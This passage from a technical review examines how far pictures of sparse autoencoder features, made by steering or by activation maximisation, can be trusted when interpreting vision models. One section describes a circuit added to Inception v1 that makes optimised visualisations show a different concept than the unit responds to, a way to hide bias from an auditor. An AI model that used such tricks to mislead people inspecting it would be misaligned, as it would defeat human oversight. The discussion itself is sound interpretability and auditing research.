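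The researchers recruited 323 people online and gave different groups different reference images. Without any reference images, participants were right 60% of the time, perhaps because they could guess that covering the main object would have a larger effect. Accuracy rose to about 67% with optimised images, but it was equally high with photographs or a mixture of the two. Blurring everything except the most important part of each photograph made no clear difference. Participants apparently learned no more about causes from optimised images than from ordinary examples.

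These results don't transfer directly to steering pictures. The participants studied a network's own units, which may respond to several unrelated things, whereas sparse autoencoder features tend to have more uniform meanings. The pictures also showed what makes a unit activate, rather than how the unit affects the output. But the studies show that a picture can be better in theory at isolating causes without helping people more in practice.

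More recent work continues to test pictures of what activates a unit. *VITAL* (2025) introduces another way of making such pictures and includes a user study in which people again try to predict how covering parts of an image affects a unit. A search found no comparable human study of steering pictures. Daujotas reports that even relatively untrained users learned to change images in meaningful ways with his tool, but this was an informal observation, and he didn't measure whether they could predict a feature's effect before trying it.

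### Predicting effects instead of activations

Most of these tests check predictions of activation, which puts descriptions of effects at a disadvantage. If a feature responds to birds on branches but makes the output more branch-like, a description of branches correctly describes its effect but may poorly predict which images activate it. A more suitable test for an effect picture is whether it predicts how steering the feature will change another image.

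*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* comes closest to such a test. The researchers strengthened features in Stable Diffusion's text encoder and gave an AI model four sample images to find the keywords that best distinguished steered images from unsteered ones. They chose one keyword, such as "elderly" or "desert", as the feature's label. They used CLIP to check whether adding the label to a prompt made it match the steered images better.

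Adding the label raised the average similarity from 0.216 to 0.228 over 100 combinations of prompts and labels. The increase is statistically significant but small compared with the effect of steering. The unsteered images had a similarity of 0.264 to their original prompts, so steering lowered it by 0.048 and adding the label recovered only a quarter of that. The comparison also lacks a control with labels from other features, so it's hard to know how much of the increase comes from having the right label and how much would come from adding any descriptive word.

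A stronger test would show people a feature's icon, its top examples or both, then ask them to choose the correct result of steering the feature in a new picture. The incorrect options could come from similar features. This would measure whether an icon made from one baseline helps people predict the feature's effects on other images, which they need to do before using it to edit an image.

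## When the picture misrepresents the feature

An icon can be too vague for a viewer to predict the feature's effects from it. It can also be clear but wrong, and the viewer cannot detect that error from the picture alone.

### Features with no visual form

In Goodfire's dictionary for SDXL Turbo, feature 770 is active only in the four corners of an image and feature 6214 only along the top border. SDXL Turbo receives no explicit information about where each patch lies, so these features probably belong to a grid of positions that the model has learned. Goodfire reports that the icons and labels for such features are often misleading or impossible to interpret.

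A feature that marks a corner of the image represents a position, but its icon still has to show something there. Surkov and colleagues make icons by adding the feature to all 256 patches, so the middle of the image also carries the signal that normally marks a corner. What the model then draws reveals little about corners, yet a labelling model that sees only the icon will probably still name an object.

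A better picture would show the feature's average activation at each of the 256 positions over many unrelated images. The four corner patches make up 1.6% of the grid. If they hold nearly all the activation regardless of what the images contain, the feature represents position. Goodfire saw the same pattern when it grouped features that are active together. Some groups formed stripes along the borders, so Goodfire removes position features before grouping.

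Other icons fail by showing almost nothing. The CLIP features that barely changed the template in Kandinsky's icons tended to represent text or fine compression artefacts, the small flaws that appear when software shrinks an image file. Many of the most active features in that dictionary concern such properties, including image borders, compression artefacts and slight differences in light.

If the template doesn't change, CLIP may register a property that Kandinsky doesn't render, the steering may be too weak, or the feature may have no clear meaning. Subtracting the unsteered picture from the steered one and amplifying the difference would reveal any faint changes. A researcher could also weaken the feature in an image full of lettering, where there is something to remove.

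### Features that need a context

Goodfire's feature for hands on a distressed face takes different forms on different subjects, but an icon can show only one of them. If that form is human, a label based on the icon will be too narrow.

Feature 9820, "squaring up to fight", depends on context even more. When a user paints it between two animals, the animals turn to face each other and bare their teeth. An empty prompt names no animals, so the model has to choose them, and a viewer can't tell from one icon whether the species shown is part of the feature.

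The remedy is to steer the same feature in several contexts and look for an effect common to all of them. Gu and colleagues did this with a SigLIP 2 feature in three photographs, and strengthening it generally produced more green herbs. Three chosen examples can't establish how general the effect is.

With a generator, prompts have to supply the contexts. Goodfire found that prompts and painted features interact in unintuitive ways, particularly when they conflict, and limited prompts in its public tool to describing a style. A short prompt that names only a subject, such as "a monkey", is therefore safer than a detailed scene. Even with a short prompt, a feature may look odd because it normally works together with other features, as Goodfire's features for parts of a cat's head do.

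### Too little strength and too much

A weak push leaves the baseline unchanged, while a very strong one can erase almost everything else. Many networks rescale their activation vectors to a standard length before later layers use them. Suppose the original vector has a length of 50 and is perpendicular to the decoder vector. With α = 50, the original and added parts are each 71% as long as the combined vector. With α = 200, the added part is 97% as long and the original only 24%, so little of the baseline or the noise remains after rescaling.

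Strong pushes are common in research. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) mention experiments that multiply feature values by up to 15. They tested three common methods of altering activation vectors in language models, and all three moved the vectors away from their natural distribution. One of these methods only rebuilt the vectors with a sparse autoencoder, without strengthening any feature.

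Keeping every feature within its normal range doesn't guarantee a normal state. Grant and colleagues give an example in which natural vectors fill a disc of radius r around the origin. The vectors (r, 0) and (0, r) both lie on its edge. Taking the first entry from one and the second from the other gives (r, r), which has length r√2 and so lies outside the disc. An icon can have the same problem. Its feature may be no stronger than in real images, but it is present in all 256 patches at once with few other features, a combination that may never occur in real images.

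No single edit strength is safe for all directions. In Gu and colleagues' experiments on summary features, edits along the raw gradient broke down above 1% of the combined length of the patch vectors, while edits built from patch features kept raising the target fairly steadily up to about 20%. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) chose a separate strength for each language-model feature from 20 values between 100 and 575. Their steering performed almost as well as LoRA, a method that trains a small set of additional weights, but they also changed how they selected and labelled features, so the separate strengths may explain only part of the result.

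Visualising a feature at several strengths can expose both kinds of failure. Suppose stripes appear faintly at α = 10, become clear at 20 and turn into orange noise at 80. The effect is stable at 10 and 20 but has broken down by 80. If instead nothing changes at 40 but a tiger appears at 80, the tiger may be an artifact of the extreme strength. *Unboxing SDXL Turbo* provides sliders that let visitors change a feature's strength.

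Each strength needs to be tested with several seeds, but at an extreme strength the pictures may look alike only because the added vector has overwhelmed the noise in all of them.

### Details that the generator supplies

The robin in a CLIP icon may sit on a branch that CLIP's feature does not encode. Unsteered pictures show what the generator draws by default, and pictures steered in random directions show what it draws under any strong steering. The replacement test by Ferrando and colleagues relied on the same idea, but it averaged the results over 1,000 features, so it can't show whether a particular word in one description is accurate.

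A researcher can run a similar test on a single detail. Suppose a branch appears in an icon but in none of 20 pictures made with other features' directions at the same strength and with the same seed. If the branch had nothing to do with the chosen direction, it would be equally likely to appear in any of the 21 pictures, so the chance that it appeared only in the icon would be at most 1 in 21, or 4.8%. This is reasonable evidence for one icon. But if each of Goodfire's 10,240 icons had one accidental detail, up to about 490 of these details could pass the test.

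Another feature's direction is a stricter control than a random vector because it is more likely to produce a recognisable picture of its own. A random vector may point mostly in directions that have little effect on later layers, which can make the generator look more stable than it is.

Neither control rules out a generator bias that depends on the subject. If Kandinsky usually puts robins on branches, a branch will usually appear across seeds when the feature produces a robin, but not when other directions produce cars or buildings. To detect this bias, the researcher could prompt Kandinsky with the word "robin", without steering. If branches are just as common in those pictures, the icon provides no evidence that the feature represents them. Photographs of robins on lawns would also show whether the feature stays active without a branch.

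### Features that respond to one thing and produce another

An icon can show a feature's effect correctly and still give the wrong idea of when the feature is active. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) studied this mismatch in two sizes of the language model Gemma 2. They distinguished input features, which mainly capture patterns in the text the model receives, from output features, which have an understandable effect on the text it writes.

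For each feature, they find the 20 words that its decoder vector would favour if the model converted the vector directly into a prediction. The input score is the share of the feature's top-activating words that are on this list. For the output score, they steer the feature strongly after the neutral prompt "In my experience," and find the listed word that the model now ranks highest. If that word has rank r and probability p in a vocabulary of V words, they calculate

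P = (1 − r/V) p

The output score is P with steering minus P without it. For example, if V is 1,000 and the best listed word has rank 100 and probability 0.001 without steering, P is 0.0009. If steering moves a listed word to rank 1 and gives it probability 0.6, P becomes 0.5994, and the output score is about 0.60.

One feature responds to the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of almost zero. Steering it at medium strength had no clear effect. At high strength, the model wrote "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". Another feature has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering it at a suitable strength made the model write a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair, but at high strength the model only repeated "hair".

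Features rarely score high on both measures. Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from each layer and found mostly high input scores in the first half of the model and high output scores in roughly the last third. Features in the middle tended to score low on both. They may still do something, because both scores rely on the same list of 20 words and miss any effect the list doesn't describe.

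The distinction matters in practice. On AxBench, a benchmark for steering language models, removing features with output scores below 0.1 raised the result at one layer from 0.293 to 0.546, out of a possible 2. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also reports that selecting features only by activation statistics gives suboptimal steering.

The mismatch can arise because a feature's encoder weights differ from its decoder vector. Jørgensen and Hansen point out that a detector's weights may reflect more than the signal of interest. Suppose an activation vector is (s + n, n), where s measures branches and n measures brightness. To detect branches, the encoder must subtract the second entry from the first, so its weights are (1, −1). But adding branches changes only the first entry, so the decoder vector is (1, 0). Steering with the decoder vector therefore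 doesn't change the second entry, even though the feature's activation depends on it.

An image feature could behave like the one for "primary". For example, a feature that responds to saddles might make a generator draw a horse, so its icon would show a horse even though the feature is inactive on horses without saddles. In a real case of a similar mismatch, the top examples for Ferrando and colleagues' branch feature suggested a bird.

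Tests on image encoders give only indirect evidence of how common this is. The re-encoding check can't distinguish a mismatch from errors in drawing the image, and the concentration score in the word-list experiment on CLIP doesn't show whether a feature's effect matches what activates it.

### Effects through a pathway the model does not normally use

Steering can also produce the expected result by the wrong route. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, first described this problem for activation patching, a technique that copies part of the model's internal state from one input's run into another's. They illustrate it with a tiny network that returns its input x unchanged. It has three hidden units with values (x, 0, x), and its output is

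y = 2h₂ + h₃

The network passes x to the output through h₃. The unit h₁ also holds x but has no connection to the output, while h₂ is connected but always zero on real inputs. Patching along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 mixes h₁ and h₂ but leaves out h₃. If the original input is 1 and the other input is 5, the patch changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, exactly as if the input had been 5. This happens because the difference in h₁ gives h₂ a nonzero value, which it never has on real inputs.

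Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, a language model, when it chooses between two names to complete a sentence. Patching a direction they had learned in one component reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, while patching the whole component slightly increased it. When they removed the part of the direction with no connection to the output, the reduction fell to 13.5%, which suggests that the original effect depended on the same mechanism.

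Researchers disagree about how often this is an error. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They also argue that the practical cases are artefacts of how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Makelov and colleagues themselves note that the distinction is artificial in the tiny network, because a different choice of axes would make the suspect direction the faithful one.

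Decoder vectors may be less vulnerable than directions trained to change the output. In the tiny network, every natural activation vector lies along (1, 0, 1), so training a sparse autoencoder to rebuild these vectors does not reward including h₂ in its decoder vectors. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) found that a direction trained to change one language model's output had three times the effect of replacing the whole input. For small changes, the effects of a vector's perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so if the whole vector changes the output by 10 and one part changes it by 30, the rest must change it by −20. Training the direction to match the natural effect, instead of rewarding a larger one, removed most of the excess.

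But an icon's maker can bring back the same pressure by choosing the settings that give the most striking pictures. High strength is also a risk in itself. If a later unit responds only when a feature exceeds 1.5 times its maximum on real images, that unit never responds in normal use, but it may contribute to an icon made at 7.5 times the maximum.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, built this situation into four language models. They added units that were inactive on every test prompt. A researcher could activate half of these units by pushing too far along a natural direction. Liu and Chen could switch the units off, so they knew which successful interventions depended on them.

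They first tested whether such interventions could be recognised by the altered vector's distance from natural ones. A useful measure would usually assign a larger distance to interventions that relied on the added units than to those that did not. On a task about pronouns, two common measures did so in only 21% to 46% of comparisons, below the 50% expected by chance. So even if an altered vector looks natural, the model may not process it in the usual way.

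Liu and Chen got better results from a test further downstream. They reran the model with each later neuron limited to its range in ordinary runs with the same answer, then measured how much of the effect disappeared. The test identified the wrong route in 82% to 100% of comparisons when the added units pushed individual neurons outside their usual range. When each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the figure fell to between 39% and 70% in the three larger models.

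The problem seemed rare in two of the three families of unmodified models, GPT-2 and Pythia, where at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% on a grammar task, but only for a method designed to avoid the directions most likely to carry the real signal. These results concern language models, and they don't rule out unusual combinations of values that are each normal. The downstream test could be adapted to SDXL Turbo by limiting its later neurons to the ranges they have when it generates ordinary pictures of the same object. If the object then disappeared from the icon, an unused pathway would be a plausible cause.

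### Checks to ask for before trusting an icon

A careful reader should ask for:

1. **The unsteered picture**, made from the same baseline and with the same seed.
2. **Several strengths and at least three seeds for each**, with the strength also given as a multiple of the feature's maximum on real images.
3. **Pictures from other directions**, including other features, at the same strengths.
4. **The same feature in different contexts**, including an image that already contains it, where weakening it should remove something.
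5. **Strong and weak real examples**, along with a map of where the feature is active.
6. **A test of the route**, if someone wants to use the icon to explain how the model normally works.

The first three checks take little compute with a one-step generator. Four strengths and three seeds require 12 pictures per feature, or 122,880 for Goodfire's whole dictionary. If all features use the same strengths, 20 control directions add 240 pictures, and the same 240 can be used to check every icon. The other checks take more work, so it makes sense to reserve them for features someone intends to rely on.

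How many checks an icon needs depends on its use. Grant and colleagues stress that whether an unnatural state does harm depends on the claim a researcher wants to make. An artist who paints with a feature needs it to produce the same effect reliably, but the mechanism doesn't matter. A researcher who cites the icon as evidence of what the model represents also needs to know that the model produces the effect the same way when nobody is steering it.

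## Why feature views fall short for arbitrary models

An icon that passes all these checks still covers only one feature, at the baselines and strengths the researcher tried. Even with an icon for every feature, a user could not work out everything an unfamiliar model does. A few inputs and outputs provably don't determine how a function behaves elsewhere. Experiments on particular models have found that a dictionary describes a model's activation vectors only approximately, and that training it again can produce different features. A list of features also leaves out how the model combines them.

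### A circuit that changes the picture but not the behaviour

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) added a small circuit to a trained copy of Inception v1. The circuit changed the image that activation maximisation produces for a unit without changing how that unit responds to ordinary photographs.

The circuit starts from three signals. F is an existing unit that responds to feathers, and D is an existing unit that responds to doughnuts. E is a small classifier that gives 1 for a natural image and 0 for an image produced during optimisation. Three new units then compute

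B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F + kE − k)

A = B + C

where k is a constant at least as large as any activation of D or F. Suppose k = 100, D = 3 and F = 8. For a photograph, E = 1, so B = 0, C = 8 and A = 8. During optimisation, E = 0, so B = 3, C = 0 and A = 3. Unit A therefore copies the feather unit on photographs and the doughnut unit during optimisation. A researcher who optimises an image for A gets a doughnut, although A ignores doughnuts in photographs.

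The classifier can easily tell optimisation images from photographs, because the optimisation starts from noise and never passes through anything like a photograph. It classified 99.49% of held-out images correctly. Geirhos and colleagues could shuffle the visualisations of the whole last layer by copying the circuit for every unit in it. They could also make the optimisation produce the Mona Lisa by replacing D with a filter containing a fixed image. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

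Another version needs no classifier, because optimised images usually excite a unit far more than any photograph does. The researchers gave a different network, ResNet-50, extra components that stay at zero for photographs and dominate at higher activations. All 512 units in one layer then had nearly identical optimised images, and the network's accuracy didn't change.

Both versions require someone to alter the model, for example a company that wants to hide a bias from an outside auditor. The circuit also leaves the pictures of D and F unchanged, so it hides less from an auditor who looks at every unit. But Geirhos and colleagues found a related problem in the unaltered Inception v1. They compared the activations from a class's optimised images with those from photographs of the same class. In roughly the first two thirds of the network, the two sets of activations were about as dissimilar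 as those from photographs of different classes. The network classified the optimised images correctly, but it processed them largely differently from photographs.

Their verbal and formal definitions of an unreliable method are not equivalent. In words, a method is unreliable if someone can change a unit's picture without changing its behaviour on relevant data. The formula requires two units with the same picture and different behaviour. The circuit meets both definitions, because units A and F behave alike on photographs but have different pictures, and units A and D have the same picture but behave differently.

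### What a maximum and a minimum leave open

The circuit is a single example. To find out when optimised pictures are guaranteed to be reliable, Geirhos and colleagues treat understanding a unit as being able to predict its activation. The unit is a function f that turns an image into an activation between 0 and 1. The user knows which images give the lowest and highest activations, and the values of those activations, and must predict f(x) for any other image x. The measure of error is the largest error over all images.

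A user who always guesses the midpoint between the lowest and highest activations is never wrong by more than half the range. By the theorem, no other way of using the same information can guarantee a smaller error for arbitrary functions, even if the user knows the function is a neural network.

Two functions of a single input x between 0 and 1 show why:

f(x) = max(0, 2x − 1)

g(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − 2x)

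The functions f and g both have a minimum of 0 at x = 0 and a maximum of 1 at x = 1. f stays at 0 until x = 0.5 and then rises, while g rises until x = 0.5 and then stays at 1. At x = 0.5, f is 0 and g is 1, so any single prediction of the value there is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. Each function also reaches one of its extremes along its flat part, but tilting that part slightly would remove the ties and barely change the gap. The proof uses functions of this shape, and a network with one ReLU unit can compute either of them.

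Geirhos and colleagues then ask how much a user would have to know about the function in advance.

| What the user knows about the function | Can the user predict its values? | Can the user tell whether a value is nearer the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network, even one that fits some data distribution perfectly | No | No |
| It consists of linear pieces | No | No |
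| It only rises, or only falls, as its inputs increase | No | No |
| It is convex, so it never bends downwards | No | No |
| Its rate of change never exceeds a known limit L | No | Only if L is small |
| It is linear, apart from a constant, with several inputs | No | No |
| It is linear, apart from a constant, with one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

Knowing where a linear function of several inputs reaches its minimum and maximum, and its values there, may not be enough to determine the function. For example, x₁ and 1 − x₂ both have a minimum of 0 at (0, 1) and a maximum of 1 at (1, 0), but at (1, 1) the first gives 1 and the second gives 0.

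The limit L matters because it rules out sudden changes. The functions f and g both change at a rate of 2 where they rise. If the user knew that the rate never exceeded 1, the only function that could rise from 0 to 1 over the available distance would be the straight line y = x. Image classifiers are not normally built with such a low limit.

"No" in the table describes the worst case. For almost every function in the class, another function has the same extremes, and the user's prediction method fails on at least one function with those extremes. Optimised pictures can still be useful. In the experiments by Borowski and colleagues, people who saw such pictures did better than chance. Geirhos and colleagues explain that a person's way of reading the pictures may suit the units tested, but the person can't know in advance which units it suits. Researchers don't yet know how often ordinary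 training produces units that mislead people. The counterexamples are simple functions, so there is no obvious reason why training would not produce them.

Showing more images of the same kind wouldn't remove the problem, because two functions can agree on their five or ten highest points and still differ nearby. The same argument applies to top-activating examples. Geirhos and colleagues therefore recommend using optimised pictures to explore a model, but not to confirm a claim about it.

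### The same problem for pictures of effects

The theorem doesn't apply directly to pictures made by steering, which show the output at a chosen baseline and strength rather than the input that maximises an activation. But a simple argument, which Geirhos and colleagues don't make, leads to a similar limit. A feature's effect at one baseline determines its effect at another only if the feature changes the output by the same amount whatever else is present.

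Suppose c is 1 if an image contains a person and 0 if it doesn't, and a is the strength of a feature, from 0 to 1. Two networks compute the brightness of the background as follows:

P = 4 + 2c + 3a

Q = 4 + 2c + 3a − 6 max(0, c + a − 1)

| Image | Feature off, P and Q | Feature fully on, P | Feature fully on, Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| No person (c = 0) | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| Person (c = 1) | 6 | 9 | 3 |

Q differs from P by a single ReLU unit. When no person is present, they agree at every strength, because c + a − 1 is never above zero. They also agree on unsteered images, with or without a person. But when a person is present, the feature brightens the background by 3 in P and darkens it by 3 in Q. No set of icons made from a blank start, at any strength in this range, could show this difference.

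More baselines help, but the number needed can grow quickly. With ten yes-or-no properties of an image, there are 1,024 possible contexts, and an unrestricted model could respond to the feature differently in each. If every property changed the feature's effect by its own fixed amount, 11 measurements would be enough, one at the blank start and one for each property. How much a user can infer from a few icons therefore depends on how simply the model combines its features. The anime-style feature in FLUX, which worked with the prompt "A cartoon" but not with "A person", suggests that effects in real generators aren't simply additive.

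In principle, the deceptive circuit could also work against effect pictures. A white image or an empty prompt is always the same input, so a classifier could recognise it even more easily than an optimised image. A model's developer could then give features harmless effects on that baseline and different effects on other inputs. Steering the features in ordinary images would be an obvious way to catch this.

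### Dictionaries that change from one training run to the next

So far we have taken the features as given. But each icon depends on a decoder vector, so retraining the autoencoder could produce a different set of icons for the same model.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random seed that sets an autoencoder's initial weights. For the language model Llama 3 8B, dictionaries of about 131,000 features trained from different seeds shared only 30% of their features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activation space, but not a complete and universal list of the features a model uses.

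In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in vision models. They paired the features of two dictionaries so that the directions matched as closely as possible, then averaged the cosine of the angle between them (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones). For DINOv2, the average was about 0.5. As a first approximation, they interpret this as half the features recurring and half being new. But the average would also be 0.5 if every feature had turned by 60 degrees, which would affect a set of icons quite differently.

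Their remedy is to require each decoder vector to be a weighted average of real activation vectors, or close to one. They report much better agreement between runs. In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) attribute this agreement to the starting point. Both runs began with the same decoder vectors, so the dictionaries matched perfectly before any training. When Brzozowski and Chung started runs on a language model from different random positions, the remedy slowed convergence, at least in this test. After 50 million tokens (pieces of text), the average distance from each feature to its nearest counterpart (1 minus the cosine) was about 0.35 with the remedy and 0.17 without it.

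A feature that doesn't recur across training runs may still be meaningful. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 features each on the language model GPT-2. On average, a feature had a close counterpart in about 75% of the other runs, but most features recurred in either nearly every run or almost none. The unstable features were active less often and contributed less to the model's predictions. Removing many of them did less damage than removing far fewer stable ones.

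The unstable features also tended to occupy the same region of activation space in every run, even though their directions changed. For example, one dictionary might cover a three-dimensional region with features along its three axes, while another covers the same region but has a feature in the direction (1, 1, 1)/√3. This feature has a cosine of 0.58 with each axis, below the 0.7 that Gerasimov and colleagues require for a match. An icon from the second dictionary could therefore mix three effects that the first shows separately.

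These results make instability less worrying for someone reconstructing a model's activation vectors. They are less reassuring for someone browsing icons, because on a map with one icon per feature, rare and unstable features take up as much space as stable ones.

Features also vary with the size of the dictionary, as shown in work by Leask and colleagues that Gerasimov and colleagues cite. A general feature can also split into narrower ones. In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues mention a dictionary that represents mathematics with separate features for algebra and geometry. A user of that dictionary would find no single icon for mathematics.

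### Features that look the same but act differently

Even when two dictionaries contain the same direction, their features can act differently. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this in DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li matched each feature with its closest counterpart from another seed, removed each of the two separately from the encoder's activation vectors, and compared the resulting changes in the encoder's output. If δ is the change from removing the original feature and δ′ the change from removing its match, the error is

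ε = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²

summed over a set of images. A pair passes if ε is at most 0.25. A match whose effect has the right direction but only half the size just passes. Across three combinations of encoder, layer and dictionary size, between 12% and 70% of pairs passed. No pair passed when Li shuffled the matches or used a second dictionary with random directions, so the successes are unlikely to be accidental.

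Li also calculates the same error at the layer where the feature is removed. With decoder vectors of length 1, it is

1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine between the two decoder vectors, ρ measures how well the features' activations agree across patches, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. If c = 0.95, r = 1 and ρ = 0.95, the error is about 0.20 and Li's rule predicts a pass. If the features are active on different patches and ρ falls to 0.6, the error rises to 0.86, even though c is still 0.95. Li's rule predicted the wrong result for at most 1.3% of pairs in each of the three settings.

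An icon made by adding a decoder vector at a fixed strength depends only on the vector's direction, not on when the feature is normally active. Two features with the same direction therefore get the same icon, even if removing them from real images has different effects. Matching icons from two training runs are evidence that the direction recurs, but not that the feature is active under the same conditions.

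Li's percentages may not apply to other dictionaries. Each autoencoder learned from only 4,000 images, and in one of the three settings, an average of 552 features were active in each activation vector, compared with about ten in Goodfire's dictionary.

### Readable features from untrained networks

Readable features would be evidence of learning if they appeared only in models that had learned something. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether this is the case by replacing the weights of language models with random numbers and training autoencoders on the resulting activations. A language model then described each feature and used the description to judge which words in new text activated it.

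In many cases, features from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained ones. The scores overlapped in the largest model, which has 6.9 billion parameters, and the gap was wider in smaller models. A control in which each word received new random numbers every time it appeared scored near chance, so the test could detect a complete lack of structure.

Features from random networks tended to respond to one or a few particular words, even in later layers, while those from trained networks became less tied to specific words. Heap and colleagues suggest that text already has a structure in which only a few properties are present at once, and that a random network may preserve it. An autoencoder can then find readable features that reflect the text rather than anything the network has learned.

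These experiments used input-centric evidence. Effect pictures drawn by the model under study should be harder to mistake for signs of learning, because an untrained image generator can't draw a robin, whichever direction a researcher strengthens. But a trained model can draw sensible pictures even when the directions come from a poor dictionary.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested that possibility in trained language models. They trained some autoencoders normally and restricted others by fixing the decoder vectors or encoder weights at random values, or by keeping each decoder vector close to its random starting direction. The restricted autoencoders were nearly as interpretable as the normal ones (0.87 against 0.90) and did as well in a test of targeted edits (0.73 against 0.72). Decoder vectors in the least restricted version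 could turn by up to about 37 degrees, so not all of these dictionaries were fully random. Even so, a successful edit is weak evidence that a dictionary has found the directions the model uses.

Li's comparison was more discriminating, since no pair passed when one dictionary had random directions. It tests whether two independently trained features have the same effect, which is stricter than testing whether a feature has some useful effect.

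Korznikov and colleagues also tested four types of autoencoder on artificial data they built from known features. Each vector had 100 entries and was a sum of about 20 features from a set of 3,200. When some features were much more common than others, all four types explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, mostly the common ones, and the best recovered 43%. An autoencoder can therefore rebuild much of an activation vector without finding most of the features that produced it.

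### What the residual leaves out

More directly, feature views omit whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Daujotas's first dictionary for CLIP explained 88% of the variance on ImageNet images, and his later one explained 65% on a more varied collection from the web. No feature captures the remaining 12% and 35%, so users have no icon or slider for that variance.

The residuals are larger than these percentages might suggest, because variance is measured in squared lengths. The residual's typical length is √0.12, or about 35%, of the vectors' typical distance from their average for the first dictionary, and √0.35, or about 59%, for the second. The larger residual doesn't necessarily make the second dictionary worse, because it had half as many features and Daujotas thinks the web images were harder to compress.

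Since steering methods usually keep the residual, it continues to affect the output even though the interface doesn't show it. If a user turned off every feature, the activation vector would become

h − Wz = b + r

Unlike the constant offset b, the residual r varies from image to image, so two images could produce different outputs even with every slider at zero.

Explained variance is also a poor measure of how important the missing part, or residual, is. If lighting accounted for 99% of the variance in an activation vector and the shape of a bird's beak for the other 1%, a dictionary that captured only the lighting would explain 99% of the variance but be useless for showing how the model identifies birds. In other cases, the residual may be mostly noise. Chatzoudis and colleagues found that CLIP lost accuracy when it classified images from reconstructions alone, which suggests that residuals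 can contain a lot of important information.

Users may also be unable to interpret much of what the dictionary does capture. Kulkarni and colleagues removed features one at a time from a dictionary for CLIP and measured how much the reconstruction worsened. Features that scored below average on both interpretability and steering contributed about four times as much to the reconstruction, on average, as features that scored above average on both. An interface that hides unclear features could therefore hide much of what the autoencoder uses to rebuild the vector.

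### From a list of features to a computation

Even if a dictionary had no residual, stayed the same across seeds and had an accurate icon for every feature, a user would not know how the model computes each set of features from the previous one.

Imagine two models that both have features for wheels, windows and cars. Model P recognises a car by combining the other two features:

car = max(0, wheels + windows − 1)

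Model Q recognises a car by its outline and uses wheels and windows for other purposes. On an ordinary photograph of a car, the wheel, window and car features all have an activation of 1 in both models, and their icons could be identical. If a researcher removes the wheel feature, the car feature falls to 0 in model P but stays at 1 in model Q. The models differ in the connections between their features, which a list of features doesn't include.

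Icons of single features can also miss effects that need several features at once. In P, strengthening either wheels or windows alone from 0 to 1 doesn't activate the car feature, but strengthening both does. Surkov and colleagues suspected something similar in SDXL Turbo, where features in one block seemed to need other features to have a visible effect.

Testing every combination of features would be impractical. Goodfire's dictionary of 10,240 features has about 52 million possible pairs and 179 billion groups of three. Real images narrow the search, since a patch with ten active features has only 45 pairs to test. But researchers would have to repeat this for many patches and images, and features in different patches can also interact. The transcoders in *DifFRACT* take a different approach by modelling part of a layer's computation.

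A feature's effect also depends on which later components use it. Kulkarni and colleagues scored about 65,000 features in each of three systems, two that produce text from images and one, UnCLIP, that generates images. In each system, 12% to 20% of the features scored above average for both interpretability and steering, close to the 14% to 19% expected if the two scores were unrelated. Knowing that a feature responds to a recognisable concept therefore seems to reveal little about whether steering it will work.

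Kulkarni and colleagues also compared 1,329 concepts, for which they had trained features directly, in both UnCLIP and LLaVA, a system that produces text. How well a concept could be steered in one system barely correlated with how well it could be steered in the other (0.06). The two systems use different versions and layers of CLIP, so the components after the encoder may not be the only cause. Still, an icon that one system draws for a visual concept may be a poor guide to the concept's effect in another.

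### Impossible in general and not yet achieved

The theorem rules out a guarantee for arbitrary functions when a user knows only their extremes. The example with P and Q shows that a user can't infer a feature's effect in every context from a blank start alone. Better optimisation or more attractive icons can't overcome either limit. Both limits apply to what a user can learn from a fixed set of pictures about inputs that nobody has tried. A researcher who has the model can still run it on any particular input and see what it does.

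Restricting the model can change this. Geirhos and colleagues propose building networks with an enforced structure, for example by making their units more linear. They tested the idea on 84 units of Inception v1, using existing data on how well people could interpret each unit. They measured how sharply the optimisation changed direction as it adjusted an image to activate the unit. People tended to interpret a unit better when the first few steps followed a straighter path (a correlation of −0.36 between turning angle and interpretability). A broader measure of straightness had almost no correlation with interpretability (0.02), so they describe the evidence as very preliminary.

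Similarly, if a network's design ensured that features changed its output only by addition, one baseline would be enough to find each feature's effect. Such a network might also be less capable, since it couldn't make a feature's effect depend on context.

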